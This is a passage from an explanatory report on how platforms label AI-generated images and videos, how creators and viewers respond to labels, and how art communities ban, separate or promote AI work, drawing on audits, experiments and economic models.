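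In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues at the research organisation AI Forensics examined the top TikTok and Instagram search results for 13 hashtags, such as #history and #pope, in Spain, Germany and Poland. Their follow-up, *Agentic AI Accounts* (2025), covers TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI content, often in large quantities. For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (2025), Kuipers collected more than 12,000 videos whose creators had used AI-related hashtags.

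| Audit | What the researchers checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts in TikTok search results | 42%, then 59% ten days later |
| Kuipers, first half of 2025 | Videos with AI hashtags | 38% on TikTok, 52% on YouTube |
| Stanusch and colleagues, August–September 2025 | Posts by 354 AI-only TikTok accounts | 43% |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 of its own test posts | 33% |
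| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 of its own test files | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes on risky subjects | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 of their own test uploads | 61% |

Indicator's first test and the deepfake count both give 33%, but they measure different things. Indicator uploaded files it knew were AI-made to test whether platforms would label them without the uploader's help. Strangers posted the deepfakes, and they might have labelled the posts themselves or used files without any signal. An upload test is therefore a fair measure of how well a platform detects signals, but it probably overstates how much AI content the platform identifies in everyday use.

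The audits also count different things as labels. Stanusch and colleagues accepted a hashtag or a sentence in the caption, as TikTok's own rules did, while Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only official labels. Kuipers selected videos by hashtag, so every creator in that sample had already mentioned AI. Search results also changed quickly. The labelled share on TikTok rose by 17 percentage points in ten days, even though the researchers used the same hashtags. A difference of that size between two audits therefore does not necessarily mean that a platform has improved.

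The evidence is stronger that platforms now do more of the labelling. Creators had applied all but one of the official TikTok labels in the search results from June 2025. By August 2026 they had applied 37% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found there, and TikTok had applied most of the rest.

Unlabelled AI content doesn't always break a rule, but Kuipers found that TikTok left many videos unlabelled that needed a label under its guidelines. Kuipers also found that YouTube often labelled videos that its guidelines exempted.

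### What a creator gains by hiding AI use

Platforms miss much AI-made content, so creators can often choose whether to tell viewers they used AI. As with trust, creators benefit from hiding it if the expected loss from being caught is smaller than the loss from disclosing it.

Suppose that disclosing AI use reduces a post's engagement by 7%, about the loss on TikTok, and that the platform catches one undisclosed post in three. Hiding AI use then gets more engagement on average unless being caught reduces engagement by more than 21%, because a third of 21 is 7. For example, a post that would get 1,000 likes without a label gets 930 if its creator discloses. If the creator hides the AI use and a caught post loses 150 likes, the average is 950. If a caught post loses 300 likes, the average is 900, and disclosing is better.

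Creators are always better off hiding their use of AI if the platform's only response is to add the missing label, because being caught then brings the same 7% loss as disclosing and happens only some of the time. Disclosure is worthwhile only if the platform imposes a further penalty or viewers react worse to creators who are caught than to those who disclose, as Schilke and Reimann's experiments on trust suggest they would.

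If the chance of detection is very low, losing engagement on a single post isn't enough to deter creators from leaving AI content unlabelled. In the study of AI-only accounts, TikTok had labelled only about 2.4% of the posts whose creators had disclosed nothing. At that rate, a post that was caught would have to lose nearly 300% of its engagement, which is impossible. A platform would need a penalty that affects more than the one post, such as suspending the creator's advertising income.

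The creators of these accounts don't seem to have left off labels to get more likes, however. Only 10% of them consistently labelled their posts and 30% never did, while the rest labelled some posts and not others. Someone trying to maximise likes would have little reason to be this inconsistent. Carelessness or uncertainty about the rules would explain it better. Most of the accounts that disclosed AI use in the caption did so near the start, where viewers would see it. Stanusch and colleagues also found no relevant link between a post's label and its reach, so creators had little to gain from hiding their use of AI.

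An illustrator whose followers believe the work is hand-drawn is likely to have a stronger incentive to hide AI use than an account full of AI-generated cats, because the illustrator has more to lose from a label. However, the illustrator also has more to lose from being caught.

### When a disclosure rule pays for the platform

A platform also has to decide whether it wants creators to disclose AI use. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) analyses this decision with a mathematical model, using no data from real platforms. In the model, the platform first chooses whether to require disclosure and how heavily to punish creators it catches hiding AI use. Creators then decide whether to use AI and, if there is a rule, whether to obey it. Finally, viewers see the work and any label and respond.

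Each creator makes one work. A human-made work has a quality of 1 and costs the creator c. An AI-made work has quality v, which can be above or below 1, and costs a fraction δ of c. Engagement, and therefore revenue, rises with quality, and the platform keeps a share r of the revenue. If viewers learn that a work is AI-made, they value it at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction varies between creators, and might be low for a portrait painter and high for someone who makes abstract backgrounds.

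The platform's software identifies AI work correctly with probability β. If it catches a creator who broke the disclosure rule, viewers reduce their valuation again, by a factor k, and the platform imposes a penalty p. Under the rule, a creator's expected profit is therefore:

- without AI: (1 − r) − c
- with AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δc
- with AI, hidden: (1 − r) × [β(f × k × v − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

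A creator who uses AI prefers to hide it if f is below a certain level, which is

[(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)]

Wu and colleagues use β = 0.6 and k = 0.8 in their charts. If AI work is as good as human work (v = 1) and there is no penalty, the level is 0.4 / 0.52, or about 0.77, so a creator would hide AI use if the label would reduce the work's value by more than 23%. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the level to 0.42, so a creator would hide it only if the loss were more than 58%. A 7% loss like TikTok's is too small to make hiding worthwhile in either case, because the model assumes that the software catches most undisclosed work and that viewers punish creators who are caught.

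A rule can help the platform because the creator keeps all the cost savings from AI, while the platform receives only a share of the revenue. The following invented example involves a creator whose viewers dislike AI. It uses the values from the charts (including r = 0.3 and c = 0.5) and assumes f = 0.4, v = 0.9 and δ = 0.3.

| Creator's choice | Expected revenue | Creator's profit | Platform's share |
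|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| AI, with no disclosure rule | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| AI, disclosed under a rule | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Without a rule, the creator uses AI because it is cheaper, and the platform loses almost half its income from this creator. With a rule and a small penalty for hiding AI use, the creator is better off working without AI again, and the platform's share returns to 0.30.

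The main result is that requiring disclosure raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI work and the savings from using it are both moderate. If AI work is poor, a rule mostly discourages creators from using AI, and engagement does not improve enough to compensate. If it is very good, a rule lowers the value of content that would have earned the platform money. The platform also does better without a rule if AI saves creators little. Whenever the platform adopts a rule, viewers get more information but creators' total profit falls.

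The platform's best penalty for hiding AI use also changes as AI improves. It starts high enough to stop all hiding, becomes moderate, and finally drops to zero, at which point nobody in the model works without AI. Once AI work is valuable enough, more accurate detection lowers the platform's profit because it puts labels on popular content. If this holds outside the model, platforms may have little commercial reason to fix the failures that the audits found.

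Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It requires the detection rate, β, to be above one half, but the audits suggest that platforms often catch less than that. It leaves out legal duties to label. It also assumes that viewers judge an unlabelled work only by its quality, no matter how many other works are labelled, but evidence from an art platform contradicts this.

### Hiding AI use on an art platform

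Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, studied a digital art platform that first required artists to disclose AI use, and later began reading files' metadata to label AI works automatically. They compared behaviour shortly before and after each of these policy changes, a method called regression discontinuity in time.

Hiding AI use became less common after the disclosure rule, as Wu and colleagues' model would predict for a rule with a credible penalty. It rose again once automatic detection arrived, contrary to the model, in which more accurate detection should make hiding less attractive. Du and colleagues attribute this rise to artists adapting to detection rules they could predict. While artists didn't know how the platform might catch them, any undisclosed work carried some risk. Once they knew what the software checked, those who wanted to hide their AI use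 could judge the risk and avoid most of it. Detection may therefore have become more likely on average but less likely for artists determined to evade it.

Unlabelled works also gained engagement and sales after the change, which Du and colleagues attribute to buyers taking a missing label as a sign of human work. This gives creators more reason to hide their use of AI. If unlabelled posts in the earlier illustration gained 5% while labelled ones still lost 7%, the gap would grow to 12 points. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to exceed 36 points, up from 21, for disclosure to be the better choice.

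The result is less certain than one from a randomised experiment. Anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a new AI tool or an influx of artists, could have affected the figures. The researchers also had to identify AI works whose makers were hiding their use of AI, which is as hard for researchers as for a platform. If their method recognised some kinds of AI work better than others, a change in what artists uploaded could look like a change in how honestly they labelled it.

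Du and colleagues conclude that stronger enforcement can weaken deterrence by removing uncertainty. A platform could respond by keeping its detection methods vague, but artists whose hand-made work gets an AI label need to know what triggered it to appeal. C2PA is also a published standard, so a platform that relies on it can't keep its method secret for long.

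## What happens to works without a label?

When a platform labels some posts, viewers also draw conclusions about the rest. They may take a missing label as a sign that a person made the work, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Or the labels may remind them how much AI content is around and make them suspicious of everything, including human work.

One worry is that labelling some content makes people trust unlabelled content more. In research on fact-checking, Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people believed the headlines without one slightly more, as if those had passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, this "implied truth effect" persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First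 Draft asked whether labels on manipulated media would similarly make everything else look untouched.

Both reactions can be reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a viewer sees 100 posts and 10 have an AI label. A viewer who thinks the platform labels all AI work should conclude that the other 90 are human-made. A viewer who thinks it labels only one AI post in three should conclude that 20 of those 90 are AI-made, which gives each unlabelled post about a 22% chance of being AI-made. If that viewer had previously assumed that one post in ten was AI-made, they now have good reason to trust unlabelled posts less than before.

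### Twelve Instagram posts

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested how labels affect people's responses to the pictures around them. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained images generated or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

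One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| Picture | Change in rating compared with the group that saw no labels |
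|---|---|
| AI image labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI image labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled pictures | +0.019 |
| Real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images only | +0.011 (not reliable) |

The rise for unlabelled pictures was small, at 0.057 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the drop for labelled ones. The two labels may have worked equally well because the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI.

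Part of this spillover is an improvement, since people who rate a real photograph as more authentic are judging it more accurately. The harm comes from the unlabelled AI images, for which the estimated rise in perceived authenticity was smaller. Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to establish that the rise differs between the two kinds of picture. Their participants were also young and skilled with the internet, and only 20 were 55 or older.

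Other experiments suggest that the effect occurs beyond this sample. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which a total of 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues described earlier, the effect extended to false claims posted with human-made pictures.

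Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found only limited evidence of an implied authenticity effect for political images. They attribute the near-zero total to two reactions that cancelled out, because seeing labelled AI images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general. Both reactions may therefore be present even when a study finds no overall change.

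### What a ratio of one fifth means in a feed

Labelling one AI image lowers belief in it by about as much as the spillover raises belief in five unlabelled pictures. Whether labels reduce belief in AI images overall therefore depends on the share of them, c, that the platform labels:

average change in belief = 0.019 × (1 − c) − 0.091 × c

The labels' benefit and the spillover cancel when c, the share of AI images that the platform labels, is about 17%. If the platform labels a third, roughly the share that auditors found for deepfakes on risky subjects, average belief falls by 0.018, and the spillover cancels about two fifths of the labels' benefit. If it labels only a tenth, average belief rises by 0.008, so people are slightly more taken in than they would be without labels.

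The break-even point could be anywhere from about 6% to 25%, given the margin of error for the spillover. It is 11% if we use the lower figure for unlabelled AI images alone. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment on headlines, the spillover was about a third of the warning's effect, which would imply a break-even point of 26%.

The formula also assumes that the spillover stays the same however many labels people see. Participants in the German experiment saw labels on a quarter of their posts. Someone who sees one label in a hundred posts may not notice it, or may not expect the platform to label all AI-generated posts, so the spillover would probably be smaller.

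A more serious problem is that the researchers chose at random which images to label, and a platform doesn't. People who want to deceive have the most reason to strip the signals from a file, so the unlabelled images on a real platform probably include a larger share of harmful ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues also warn against judging the spillover only by its ratio to the direct effect. A tiny increase in belief across many unlabelled fakes could still do damage.

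They suggest testing a "human-made" label as a remedy, because Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some headlines as verified removed the implied truth effect. On an art site, this could shift suspicion to human artists who haven't obtained the label.

These figures are about whether an event took place, so they can't be applied directly to paintings. The closest evidence for art comes from the platform that Du and colleagues studied, where unlabelled works gained engagement and sales once automatic labelling began. Chen and colleagues found that respondents tended to credit their favourite pictures to humans. They propose testing whether reliable disclosure has its largest effect on choices and willingness to pay for such pictures.

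### A news photograph that readers took for AI

Real pictures attract suspicion even when no nearby content is labelled. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some readers saw the original news agency photograph, and others saw a closely matched image generated by OpenAI's DALL·E. Each picture appeared with or without a line naming its source. Readers could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards they had to answer yes or no when asked whether the image was AI-generated.

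| Picture | Readers who thought it was AI | Readers who asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph without a credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with its credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image without a label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with a label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Almost half the readers took the uncredited photograph for AI, and the credit reduced that share only slightly. The question had no "unsure" option, and people who were guessing would split about evenly, so this doesn't mean that half of them actively distrusted the picture. Even with the label, almost half the readers of the AI version answered wrongly, although people typically spent more than a minute and a half on the article. Many probably never read the line under the picture.

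Newsletter requests hardly differed between the four groups. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects of more than roughly 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but not smaller ones.

The result changed when Adena and colleagues separated readers who had judged the picture's origin correctly from those who hadn't. The AI image lowered requests by about ten percentage points among readers who were right and raised them by about the same amount among those who were wrong. This reversal follows from how the groups are defined. Among readers who were wrong, those shown the AI image thought it was real, and those shown the photograph thought it was AI. The increase therefore comes from comparing people who believed they had seen a photograph with people who believed they had seen AI, and it doesn't show that AI pictures attract readers when nobody notices their origin.

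When the researchers grouped readers by whether they thought the picture was AI-generated, its true origin made no difference. Readers who thought they had seen AI asked for the newsletter less often and rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy, even if the picture was a real photograph. Readers' suspicion therefore seems to harm honest publishers too.

But readers said whether they thought the picture was AI after deciding about the newsletter, so someone who disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture AI. Adena and colleagues therefore used the randomly assigned labels, which changed what people believed about the picture. This analysis supported the idea that believing a picture is AI lowers trust in the site, but its estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected them. The label raised the share of readers who recognised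 the AI image by only about six percentage points. If believing a picture is AI lowers requests by ten points, the label would reduce them by about 0.6 of a point, far too little for this experiment to detect.

A few readers applied the label to content it didn't cover. One saw the line under the AI image and assumed that the whole article was AI-generated, although people had written it.

### Real work that looks artificial

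Viewers who suspect that an unlabelled image is AI-generated often can't tell by looking. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players correctly identified images as real or AI-generated 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

When works have no label, people's mistakes about what is AI-generated may harm original work most. De Winter et al. (2025) found that people use a futuristic look as a sign that a picture is artificial. When an AI image of a futuristic design appeared beside a real image of a standard one, 91% of answers were correct. The same habit could lead people to accept a conventional-looking fake and to dismiss a real but unusual design. People could also mistake an illustrator's strange style for AI, though the experiment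 did not test paintings.

Platforms make this kind of mistake too. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" in 2024, after photographers objected. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the new label as a generic tag that links to further details. The old wording suits a generated picture but misdescribes a photograph that someone has only retouched with an AI tool. The new wording is fairer to photographers but gives viewers less information.

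Even researchers who choose their pictures carefully can find it hard to distinguish AI-generated images from edited photographs. One of the altered images in the German experiment was a photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg with new words on her protest sign. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that this may have been ordinary photo editing, in which case the correct label would be "Misleading" rather than "AI-generated". One discussion group held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues thought creators needed a way to appeal against wrong labels. An appeal can correct a platform's label but can't resolve an accusation in the comments.

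### Accusations on Reddit

Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, studied such accusations in 57 art communities on Reddit. Their data end in 2023, so they cover only the initial reaction to image generators. The researchers searched posts and comments for words related to AI, then had a language model classify whether the text claimed that the attached picture was AI-made. The model agreed with the researchers' labels on 84% of a sample of comments by users other than the poster, so the counts are approximate.

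Among about 5.9 million posts with pictures or other media, creators disclosed AI use in 5,998, and other users alleged it in 4,375. Together, these made up less than 0.5% of media posts in 2022 and 2023. In 87% of the posts where other users alleged AI use, the creator had not disclosed any.

Disclosures peaked in August 2022 and then declined. Accusations began to rise sharply at about that time and stayed high for longer. Makers probably became less willing to admit using AI, and viewers probably became more suspicious of everyone. Matatov and colleagues did not try to establish which accusations were correct, so their data don't show how many of the accused had not used AI.

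Popular posts were more likely to attract an accusation. The researchers jokingly call this "Botwin's Law", after Godwin's Law, which holds that any online discussion will eventually produce a comparison with Hitler. Even rare suspicion can produce this pattern. Suppose one viewer in 5,000 would accuse any given picture. A post with 500 viewers then has about a 10% chance of being accused at least once, and a post with 20,000 viewers has a 98% chance. A successful human artist should therefore expect to be accused eventually, even if nearly everyone believes them.

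Accusations also came quickly, especially in the 24 communities that banned AI work, where about 40% came within an hour of a post's first comment, compared with fewer than 30% in the 33 communities whose rules didn't mention AI. Between the start and end of 2023, the share of accusing comments that were negative rose from 28% to 51% in communities without a rule, but only from 39% to 42% in those with a ban. A clear rule may have made the arguments less bitter, but communities that adopt bans may also differ in other ways.

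### Drawing live to prove authorship

An artist accused of using AI has to prove that something didn't happen. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, describe how one Chinese community tries to solve this problem. Its members commission anime-style drawings, often of characters they have invented, and pay for a person's labour as well as for the picture. When they suspect AI, they may propose an "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet:

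1. Someone accuses an artist of using AI, and either side proposes the bet.
2. They agree on rules and stakes, commonly two or three times the price of the artist's commissions. A third person, the intermediary, holds the money.
3. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream. The accuser usually sets the subject and often reveals it only once the stream has begun, so that nobody can prepare an AI image.
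4. Artists and experienced buyers compare the new drawing and the way the artist works with the disputed picture, then vote on whether AI made the earlier one.

The researchers interviewed 17 people, of whom 11 were accusers, five were intermediaries and three were accused artists (two people had two roles). No artist had won any of the bets the interviewees took part in. In one vote, 157 of 202 people decided that the artist had used AI, and in another, 252 of 287 did. One interviewee estimated that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves this way.

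Those results may mean that accusers choose their targets well, since another interviewee thought that artists without visible problems rarely get challenged. They may also mean that the test is hard to pass. The interviews aren't enough to separate the two explanations, particularly since so few of the interviewees were accused artists.

The test measures skill better than it establishes how the picture was made. It can expose someone whose drawing is far below the level of the disputed picture. But a skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, and an honest artist who works slowly or gets nervous could fail. Participants described artists who avoided correcting a line because a revision might look suspicious. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full working day while viewers mocked the attempt. Another believed that finishing a drawing by hand would be enough to win,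 and learned only after losing that it wasn't.

Accused artists have little choice about taking part in these bets, because many people read a refusal as a confession. Other attempts to prove innocence can also backfire. When one artist published a video of the drawing process, viewers treated the lack of a rough draft as further evidence of AI. Artists who lose a bet can lose commissions and their certification on commission sites as well as the stake. One accused artist reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case for insult, although that bet had been cancelled before any verdict.

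Platform labels can start these disputes but rarely settle them. One artist first learned they were suspected of using AI from a risk warning on their shop page, and another protested publicly after the commission site Mihuashi identified their images as AI-generated. Members had also found suspected AI work by certified artists and in featured rankings. This weakened their confidence in the platforms' checks, so a missing label does little to reassure these buyers.

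Artists keep sketches, project files and recordings in case they are accused of using AI. Shen and colleagues suggest that some may also avoid changing their style, because a sudden change can attract suspicion. Most of the people they interviewed still thought the bets were worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent to secret AI use. The community has put much less effort into restoring the reputations of artists it wrongly accuses. The stake was partly meant to compensate these artists, but it can't bring back clients who left during the dispute.

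## What happens when an art platform bans, separates or promotes AI work?

Artists posted less on one Chinese platform after it launched an image generator, and slightly more on another after it banned AI art. On Pixiv, which accepts AI work and keeps it apart from human work, viewers saved a lot of the AI work, but human illustrators lost attention and posted less. Researchers know more about how artists reacted to these policies than about how viewers did.

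### Separation on Pixiv

Pixiv introduced its rules for AI work in late October 2022. Artists must state at upload whether a work is AI-generated, and viewers can see the answer. Pixiv also announced a setting with two options, "Display" (the default) and "Display fewer", and promised separate popularity rankings for AI works.

Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected public data on the 15.2 million works posted between January 2022 and early January 2024, about 2.5 million of which had the AI tag. Weekly uploads had been stable before image generators arrived, but their peak rose from about 130,000 in October 2022 to 200,000 in May 2023. Weekly comments stayed the same. They also report no matching rise in views, but they show only AI works' share of views, so the total could still have grown somewhat.

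In early 2023, AI works made up roughly 28% of uploads and received about 20% of views, 32% of bookmarks (pictures users save to their own collections) and 12% of comments. On these figures, AI works received nearly twice as many bookmarks per view as human works (32/20 compared with 68/80).

That doesn't mean viewers preferred AI art. Users who chose "Display fewer" saw less of it, so the people who did see it were probably keener on it than the average user. And although the typical AI work got more views than the typical human one, among the top 1% of works, human art got about three times as many views as AI art.

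Wei and Tyson suggest that AI works drew few comments because viewers feel human creators are more connected to their art, and so more worth talking to. Another possible reason is that AI creators did less to start a conversation, since 42% of their works had no caption, compared with 29% of human works. Creators also tended to comment on work like their own. Human creators left about five times as many comments per human work as per AI work, while AI creators left twice as many per AI work as per human work.

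AI also changed what people found on the site. The share of adult works rose from about 20% to more than 30%, and by December 2023 over half of those works were AI-generated. Some users may therefore have filtered out AI work to avoid adult content rather than because it was made with AI.

These data can't isolate the label's effect. NovelAI, an image generator that specialises in anime, launched on 3 October 2022, weeks before Pixiv introduced its tag, filter and rankings. Any change that autumn could be due to the generator or to any of the three measures. Nearly all the AI works had the tag, so Wei and Tyson had no comparison group of unlabelled AI works.

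The fall in new human creators is even weaker evidence. Pixiv gained 69,326 between January and April 2022 and 66,463 in the same months of 2023. Wei and Tyson report a 4.3% drop, but the counts work out to 4.1%. They had no control group. They also classed newcomers who posted both human and AI work as "mixed", which may account for some of the drop.

### The loss of attention

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, give a better estimate of what happened to artists who were already on Pixiv. They used the difference-in-differences method described earlier, with comic artists as the control group because image generators at the time struggled to keep a character consistent between panels. AI work soon made up about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics.

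Compared with comic artists, illustrators posted about 10% fewer works after NovelAI's launch, and each illustration received roughly 30% fewer bookmarks a month. Fewer than 0.5% of existing artists had switched to AI. The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least productive half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. Illustrators whose posts mostly advertised paid work elsewhere cut back by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the others. Earlier studies found declines of 21% to 38%, and Kim and colleagues attribute these larger figures partly to those studies' focus on popular, productive artists.

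Competition for attention seems to be part of the cause. Illustrations of characters from franchises that AI users also favoured, such as the video game *Genshin Impact*, lost more bookmarks. The link with uploads was weaker and could be due to chance.

Pixiv had its tag, filter and separate rankings in place for almost all of this period. They didn't prevent the loss, though it might have been larger without them. Search results still showed AI and human works together by default. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for AI work and limits on mass uploads.

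Their estimate depends on comic artists being a fair comparison. If viewers who tired of AI illustrations turned to comics, the gap would exaggerate what illustrators lost. Wei and Tyson, by contrast, thought that long-standing creators were as active as before, but they had no control group, so ordinary growth could have hidden a loss. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an image marketplace before and after it allowed labelled AI images. Kim and colleagues report that Goldberg and Lam also found that human creators cut back.

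### What Pixiv changed in 2023

By May 2023, artists were leaving Pixiv in protest at what they saw as abuse of AI. According to Automaton's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection* (2023), the company responded by banning users from repeatedly posting works generated in a particular artist's style. It also said it would act against people who posted huge numbers of works at once, and promised to make the AI filter easier to reach because many users didn't know it existed. In a separate notice about Requests, its art commissioning service, Pixiv (2023) apologised for not keeping up with the technology and announced a policy change.

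The company went further with Fanbox, where fans pay artists a monthly subscription, and banned AI work "for the time being" (Siliconera, *Pixiv FANBOX Bans AI Art ‘for the Time Being’*). Before the ban, 16.4% of AI works on Pixiv linked to a Fanbox page, compared with 5% of human works. Weekly uploads then fell by about 10%, and the number of new creators recovered. Wei and Tyson attribute much of the fall to the stricter rules. If they are right, losing a source of income deterred AI creators more than the tag had. But Pixiv changed several rules within a month, and some human artists left at the same time, so the effect of any one rule is uncertain.

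### A generator on Lofter and a ban on Graffiti Kingdom

Two Chinese platforms made opposite choices in early 2023. On 22 February, the drawing community Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art and began reviewing works already on the site. On 6 March, Lofter, a site for art, photography and fan culture, launched a tool that generated profile pictures from text prompts. Users objected, and Lofter withdrew it two days later.

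Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose of New York University studied both cases in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. They compared artists at the same stage of membership, such as those who had been members for a year when the ban came and those who had reached one year a few months before it. The table gives their estimates of how each policy changed the share of artists who posted at least one work in a month.

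| Month after the policy | Lofter, which launched a generator | Graffiti Kingdom, which banned AI art |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2.8 percentage points | +1.6 points |
| Second | −6.5 points | +1.4 points |
| Third | −6.6 points | +0.9 points |

Lofter's uploads fell by more than 15% and stayed lower for at least six months, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). Uploads on Graffiti Kingdom rose even though its ban removed AI works from the count. The increase lasted about two months according to the same summary, but Huang and colleagues' published estimates still show a small increase after six months.

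The artists who cut back most on Lofter were the popular ones, those who also posted on other platforms, and those who disliked AI. A platform that promotes AI may therefore lose the artists viewers most want to see.

Only 7% of the complaints the researchers analysed were about the tool itself. The rest expressed wider worries, mainly that AI would replace artists, that its work was poor and that it infringed copyright. Huang and colleagues conclude that artists reacted to what the launch implied about their future on the site, which would explain why activity stayed low after Lofter withdrew the tool. Lofter also promised a separate section for AI work, but the researchers found no evidence that it opened in the following year.

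The ban's benefit is less certain than the harm from the launch. Graffiti Kingdom's ban came 12 days before Lofter's launch, so artists with accounts on both sites may have moved their work from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom. If so, Lofter's launch caused some of the increase, and a platform that banned AI when no rival was losing artists might gain less. The study measured uploads, so it doesn't show whether viewers enjoyed either site more afterwards.

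### Rules that communities write for themselves

Reddit leaves decisions about AI to the volunteer moderators of each community, or subreddit. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the published rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. Among the 227,737 subreddits present both times, the number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808 (1.2% of the total), but among the largest 1% of subreddits the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

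Lloyd and colleagues' figures imply that about one in five art communities with published rules had a rule on AI, compared with about one in 24 of all communities with rules.

They then used a language model to classify 4,458 rules about AI, after checking its labels against their own on samples:

- About 55% banned AI content outright.
- About 24% banned it with exceptions, such as fan art that a person has substantially edited.
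- About 18% required disclosure.
- About 1% required posts to be AI-made, as some groups devoted to AI art do.

Moderators' most common reasons were low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%), with ethics at only 3%. Ethical objections may be more common than that, because at least two in five rules gave none of the eleven reasons the researchers looked for. Art communities' rules on AI were more likely than others to mention copyright or attribution (26% compared with 16%).

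Lloyd and colleagues point out that moderators usually write a rule after a dispute, so communities that already agree about AI may not need one. The researchers didn't measure whether the rules changed what people posted. The closest evidence is the comparison of art subreddits in the previous section, where accusations of AI use grew more hostile in communities without a rule than in those with a ban.

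One community tried separating AI content and abandoned the policy within days. In 2025 a moderator of r/twinpeaks, a subreddit for fans of David Lynch's television series *Twin Peaks*, announced that members could post AI content if they tagged it so that others could filter it out. The moderator called this a compromise that "should keep everyone fairly happy". Members protested by flooding the subreddit with AI-generated pictures and scripts for about two days. The moderators then banned AI art and ChatGPT-style text, according to 404 Media's *Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop*.

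The tag and filter failed because they addressed a different objection from the protesters'. A former moderator who resigned over the decision told 404 Media that AI art steals from artists and damages the environment. A filter doesn't satisfy someone who believes this, because other people can still see the pictures. She also thought the announcement was condescending, and said the other moderators hadn't reviewed it. A better-prepared proposal might have been received better. The protest didn't show how many members opposed AI content, since a small group can fill a subreddit with generated pictures.

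### Serving viewers who want AI work and viewers who don't

None of these studies surveyed viewers about whether a policy served them, but a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how each policy affects people with different tastes. The hypothetical art site has 10,000 viewers, of whom 3,000 want to avoid AI art, 1,000 look for it and 6,000 don't mind either way. Only one in ten viewers with a reason to change a setting does so.

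| Policy | Viewers who see labelled AI work they want to avoid | Viewers who miss AI work they want | Possible audience for a labelled AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show AI work by default | 2,700 | 0 | 9,700 |
| Hide AI work by default | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Make everyone choose once | 0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Ban AI work | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Pixiv's policy resembles the first row, though "Display fewer" may not remove all AI work. The default matters a great deal when many users don't know the filter exists. Asking every user once, for example at sign-up, then serves both groups best.

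The figures in the last column affect whether creators disclose AI use. If the platform removes one in three undisclosed AI works before anyone sees them, a creator who hides AI use reaches 6,667 viewers on average. A creator who discloses it reaches more viewers if the platform shows AI work by default or makes everyone choose, but far fewer if the platform hides or bans AI work. Viewers who dislike AI could therefore see more undisclosed AI work under a ban than under a filter.

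A ban also needs a definition of AI use. In January 2026 the music store Bandcamp banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). That wording leaves open how much is substantial. Shen and colleagues found that members of the Chinese commission community that uses livestreamed drawing to test accused artists disagreed about whether artists could use AI for ideas, pose references or automated brushes.

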